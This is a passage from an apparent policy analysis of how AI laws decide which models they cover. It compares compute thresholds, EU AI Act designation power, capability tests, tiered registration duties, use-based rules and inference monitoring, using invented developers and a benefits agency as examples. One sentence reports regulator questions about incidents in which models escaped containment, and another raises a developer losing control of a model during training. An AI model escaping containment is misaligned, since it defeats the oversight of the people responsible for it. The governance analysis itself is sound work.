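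Anthropic has itself been unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model could give the kind of weapons help that called for stricter safeguards. It had ruled this out for earlier models but could not for this one, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. That November it concluded that Claude Opus 4.5 had not crossed the next thresholds, but warned that ruling them out was getting harder. One of those thresholds was the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic, and its evidence included a survey of its own staff.

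A company can choose caution when its tests are inconclusive, but a law needs a rule for such cases. Requiring the regulator to prove that a model is dangerous would leave uncertain models uncovered, while requiring the developer to prove that its model is safe would cover many harmless ones. The second rule seems better where the risk is mass-casualty weapons, because a missed model could do far more damage than an unnecessary audit, but it would be hard on a small developer that could not afford the tests.

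The EU's formal trigger is based on capability. Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Commission can assess with benchmarks and other tools. Compute above 10^25 only creates a presumption that a model has them. The Commission's research centre coordinated six expert reports on how to classify models (European Commission, 2025), but in practice developers still rely on the compute figure.

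### Compute first, then tests

One answer to the timing problem is to use compute as a first filter and capability tests as a second. Heim and Koessler favour this two-stage approach. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* also supports it, and argues that compute alone should never determine whether a developer may release a model.

Arnold and Bernardo (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI take a similar view in their part of *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*. They call compute an "excellent initial filter" and capability tests a particularly promising complement. They judge a trigger by how closely it tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how clearly developers can tell whether it covers them, and how easily it adapts. In their view, compute thresholds are clear and hard to evade, while capability tests track risk better and stay accurate for longer. They also prefer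 compute, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer.

They answer the objection that developers can substitute inference compute for training compute by pointing out that, for any given amount of inference compute, a model with more training tends to do better. This is a good reason to expect the most capable model in a given month to be large, but a weaker reason to ignore small models, because cheaper models have caught up with older large ones within months. In the invented example, the two-stage system would still miss C unless its first threshold were below 3 × 10^24.

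Compute is also harder to verify than supporters of compute-based rules sometimes suggest. In the paper on hardware, Ansari points out that regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check. Cloud companies could provide one fairly soon. Software that analyzes power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work. Counters built into the chips would be more reliable, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to be in use.

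### Letting a regulator name a model

Designation power lets a regulator apply a rule to a particular model that falls below its threshold. The EU is the main example. The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes designation as a complement to the compute threshold, for models with capabilities or impact equivalent to those of models above it.

The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It has to consider seven criteria from Annex XIII of the AI Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu:

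- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or a stand-in such as cost or energy use;
- the types of input and output, for example biological sequences;
- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end-users.

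Reaching 10,000 business users is not enough to make a model a systemic risk, since reach is only one of the criteria. The criterion on autonomy and tools may matter more for newer systems. The European Commission has said that either factor can be decisive for a model that powers AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. Designation can therefore reflect abilities that training compute does not measure.

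The European Commission's *Article 52* gives developers some protection. A developer whose model exceeds the 10^25 FLOP training threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. A designated developer can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of models that pose systemic risk, which would identify models as well as companies.

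Designation exists for cases like C, but the legal test can be read in two ways. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the *most advanced* models. C's model is six months behind, so on a strict reading it might not qualify. The recital instead compares a model with those "captured by the set threshold", which include GPT-4, and C's model easily beats GPT-4 at hacking. The second reading fits the purpose of designation better, though a developer would surely contest it.

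Open weights create another problem. People who download C's model don't have to register, so the two criteria based on registered users may count almost none of them. If the Commission designated the model after release, C would have to assess risks and report incidents, but nobody could retrieve the copies already downloaded. Designation would do more to make C careful about its next model than to control this one.

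The Commission does not appear to have announced a designation of any model below the threshold. The scientific panel has existed only since June 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, its early work included questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models had escaped containment. Those are the companies a compute threshold is most likely to cover anyway. The criteria may also not be updated soon, since LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed systemic-risk criteria among the matters to set aside for the year.

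Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that late that month the Commission's AI Office sent formal questions to more than 30 developers, most of which were not already in informal contact with it. The Commission can fine a developer for a false or incomplete answer. Such questions are a promising way to find developers like C, although they also covered copyright and transparency.

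Designation introduces a new error, inconsistency. A regulator might name a foreign developer but not a domestic one with a similar model, or wait until after an accident to act. A developer also can't know in advance whether the regulator will choose its model. The law could reduce both problems by requiring the regulator to publish a decision within, say, 60 days whenever a government institute finds that a small model matches one already on the list.

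### Several tests joined by "or"

A law can apply to any developer that meets at least one of several criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests "multiple sufficient thresholds", one for general capability and others for particular dangers, because a model trained on specialised data may be dangerous in one field but score badly on general tests.

Biology is the obvious field for a separate test, but such a test helps only with the dangers its drafters had in mind. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug-design tool that researchers set to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons. Executive Order 14110 had a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but MegaSyn designs small molecules, so that threshold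 would probably not have covered it however much compute it used.

Adding tests catches more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. Suppose each of three tests misses 30 percent of dangerous models and wrongly catches 2 percent of harmless ones. If their errors were unrelated, a rule covering any model caught by at least one test would miss about 3 percent of dangerous models and wrongly catch about 6 percent of harmless ones. In practice the errors are related, because a small company with a cheap model can fall below the compute, spending and revenue tests all at once.

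C is that kind of company. A test met by either 10^26 operations or $1 billion in yearly spending would give B full duties but still leave C out. Michigan's bill has lower thresholds. According to CSIS, it covers models that cost more than $5 million in compute if the developer has spent over $100 million on such work in the past 12 months. At $2 per chip-hour, C's training run would have cost about $3.4 million, so its model would fall outside this bill too.

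### Moving the line in both directions

A regulator could instead review the threshold on a schedule and move it up or down, which the FRONTIER Act would not allow. The EU comes closest to this, but it has no fixed dates for reviews. The Commission must amend the 10^25 figure "when necessary" to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. It can do so without a new law, though the European Parliament and the member states can block the change.

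Most of the public pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies. Euronews (2025) reported that in November 2025 the CCIA, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, called the threshold "outdated" and complained that the EU's reform package had not raised it. If Olson's argument holds here, a power to raise or lower the threshold may in practice be used only to raise it.

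Arnold and Bernardo propose safeguards including regular reviews with set procedures, a regulator with enough expertise, public notice, and a clause that states the law's purpose. In their example, updates could extend the law only to models that are the most advanced in some field or that "materially and substantially increase the risk of harm X". This would prevent a regulator from applying a law on catastrophes to ordinary chatbots.

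Their example also shows why a single threshold is not enough. A threshold meant to cover the most advanced models should rise as training runs grow, while one meant to cover a fixed danger, such as help with a weapon, should fall as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for that danger halves every year, a threshold reset every two years will be four times too high just before each reset. Yearly resets would cut that to a factor of two.

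Lowering the threshold enough to include C would also bring in many harmless models, so lowering it makes more sense for light duties than for audits.

### A light duty for everyone

A tiered law gives every developer a small duty and adds heavier ones above a threshold. The EU and the American states already use tiers, but the state laws start their lowest tier at 10^26 operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a 2024 American proposal that started lower. Developers of smaller models would have had to register them and run benchmarks, while developers of the largest models would have needed a permit before training or release.

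The light duty has to cover danger to be of much use. The form might require developers to report the training compute, any tests of whether the model can help with weapons or hacking, the results, and a contact who must report serious incidents. C would then have to reveal what its tests had found, and a regulator with designation power would know which models to examine. C could still avoid reporting bad results by running no tests, so the form should at least require it to disclose that it ran none.

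Filing would cost each developer little. If each form took $2,000 of staff time, filing for the roughly 330 models that Epoch AI had found or suspected to be above 10^23 operations by July 2025 would cost about $650,000 in total. Finding developers that didn't file would be harder, particularly foreign ones that publish weights and have no American office.

Arnold and Bernardo would also let developers leave a tier with stricter rules. For example, a regulator could exempt a model that had not contributed to a specific risk after months in use. This is sensible when the model runs on its developer's servers, where the developer can watch for misuse. An absence of reports is much weaker evidence for open-weight models, because people can run them where the developer can't see how they are used.

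### Rules for the use, whoever built the system

None of these designs helps the person whose benefits stop because of the agency's fraud score. The harm comes from how the agency uses the vendor's tool, which could be a simple statistical model with no dangerous capabilities and hardly any training compute.

The EU's rules on high-risk AI are based on use. The AI Act lists eight sensitive areas, including employment, education and law enforcement, and sets requirements for the systems used in them, whatever their size. Public benefits are also on the list, so in the EU the vendor would have to manage risks, keep records and design the tool for human oversight, and the agency would have duties as the deployer. These rules do not apply until December 2027. Colorado's law on automated decisions and the White House memorandum on high-impact AI are also based on use, but they impose fewer duties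 or cover a narrower group of users.

A use-based rule does not cover unlisted uses. When the Commission proposed the AI Act, it estimated that 85 percent of AI systems would have no requirements. The Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year, which should help. The Act also exempts some tools that only do preparatory work for a decision, and agencies and vendors might read this exemption broadly. It does not apply to systems that profile individuals, so a fraud-scoring system probably would not qualify.

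Use-based rules are a poor defence against catastrophes. Someone who wants to attack a power grid with C's model will ignore a requirement to file an impact assessment. These rules also offer little protection if a developer loses control of a model during training, before anyone has put it to a listed use.

### Duties when a model runs

Some researchers would regulate inference, the stage at which people use a model, as well as training. Regulators could require companies that run models for customers to check who their largest customers are, keep records of heavy use and cut off dangerous activity. These rules would cover abilities that appear only when a model gets more time or better tools.

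In *Beyond Training*, Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or controlling inference. Fifteen rely on technology that commercial providers already use. That count reflects only whether the basic technology exists, not whether it is good enough for a regulator. A second person checked seven of the ratings, agreed with five and rated the other two one step more cautiously.

The mechanisms also depend on a company's cooperation. Ansari finds none of them adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into the model. C's users can run its weights on their own machines, where no provider monitors them. Inference duties would therefore be more effective for A and B than for C.

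Choosing a numerical trigger for inference would be hard too. Suppose a law applied to any customer who used 10^22 operations in a month. At the price AISI paid to run DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that is about $1,200 of use, which a small software company could easily reach. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says developers rarely publish the data needed to estimate inference compute. To tell an attacker from a programmer, a provider would have to look at what customers are doing, which intrudes on privacy much more than counting the operations in a training run.

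### How the designs compare

The table assumes that each design applies on its own and that the "or" test combines 10^26 operations with $1 billion in yearly AI spending. The ratings for cost and enforceability are rough judgements.

| Design | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | State agency and its vendor | Cost | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Covered if its model passes the danger line | Same as A | Covered, if the test finds the hacking ability | Outside | High, since experts must test each model | Weak to moderate, because results are open to dispute |
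| Compute threshold with EU-style designation | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties once the regulator acts | Outside | Low for most developers, but the regulator needs experts | Good for future models, poor for weights already released |
| Tests joined by "or" | Full duties | Full duties | Outside | Outside | Moderate | Good for spending, moderate for compute |
| Threshold that moves both ways | Full duties, unless the line rises above its model | Same as A | Outside, unless the line falls below 3 × 10^24 | Outside | Low, but rises quickly if the line falls | Moderate, because developers report their own compute |
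| Light duty for all general-purpose models, heavier above a compute line | Full duties | Full duties | Registration and incident reports | Outside | Low per developer | Moderate, but weak for foreign developers |
| Rules on use | Only for listed uses | Only for listed uses | Only for listed uses | Covered | Moderate, spread over many users | Moderate for agencies and firms, very weak for criminals |
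| Duties on inference | Covered where it serves customers | Same as A | Mostly outside, because users run the weights | Outside | High, including the loss of privacy | Good with cooperative providers, poor otherwise |

The gap that B falls into is the easiest to close. Any compute test without a revenue condition would give B the same duties as A, and regulators already have to work out B's compute to know that it is a frontier developer. B, which spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year, would have to write a framework and perhaps undergo an audit.

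Designation power depends on an attentive regulator. Combining it with a light duty to register models would work better than using either alone, because the regulator would learn from registration which models exist and could use designation to act on what it learns. For California, that would mean a registration threshold well below 10^26 operations and a power for a state agency to designate individual models. The legislature would have to give the agency more discretion than it was willing to give the attorney general in 2025. The Department of Technology could recommend such a change in its first report on SB 53's definitions.

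The benefits agency needs a separate rule on how it uses AI, with someone outside the agency to check compliance. Lowering a frontier threshold by any amount would not help the agency's claimants.
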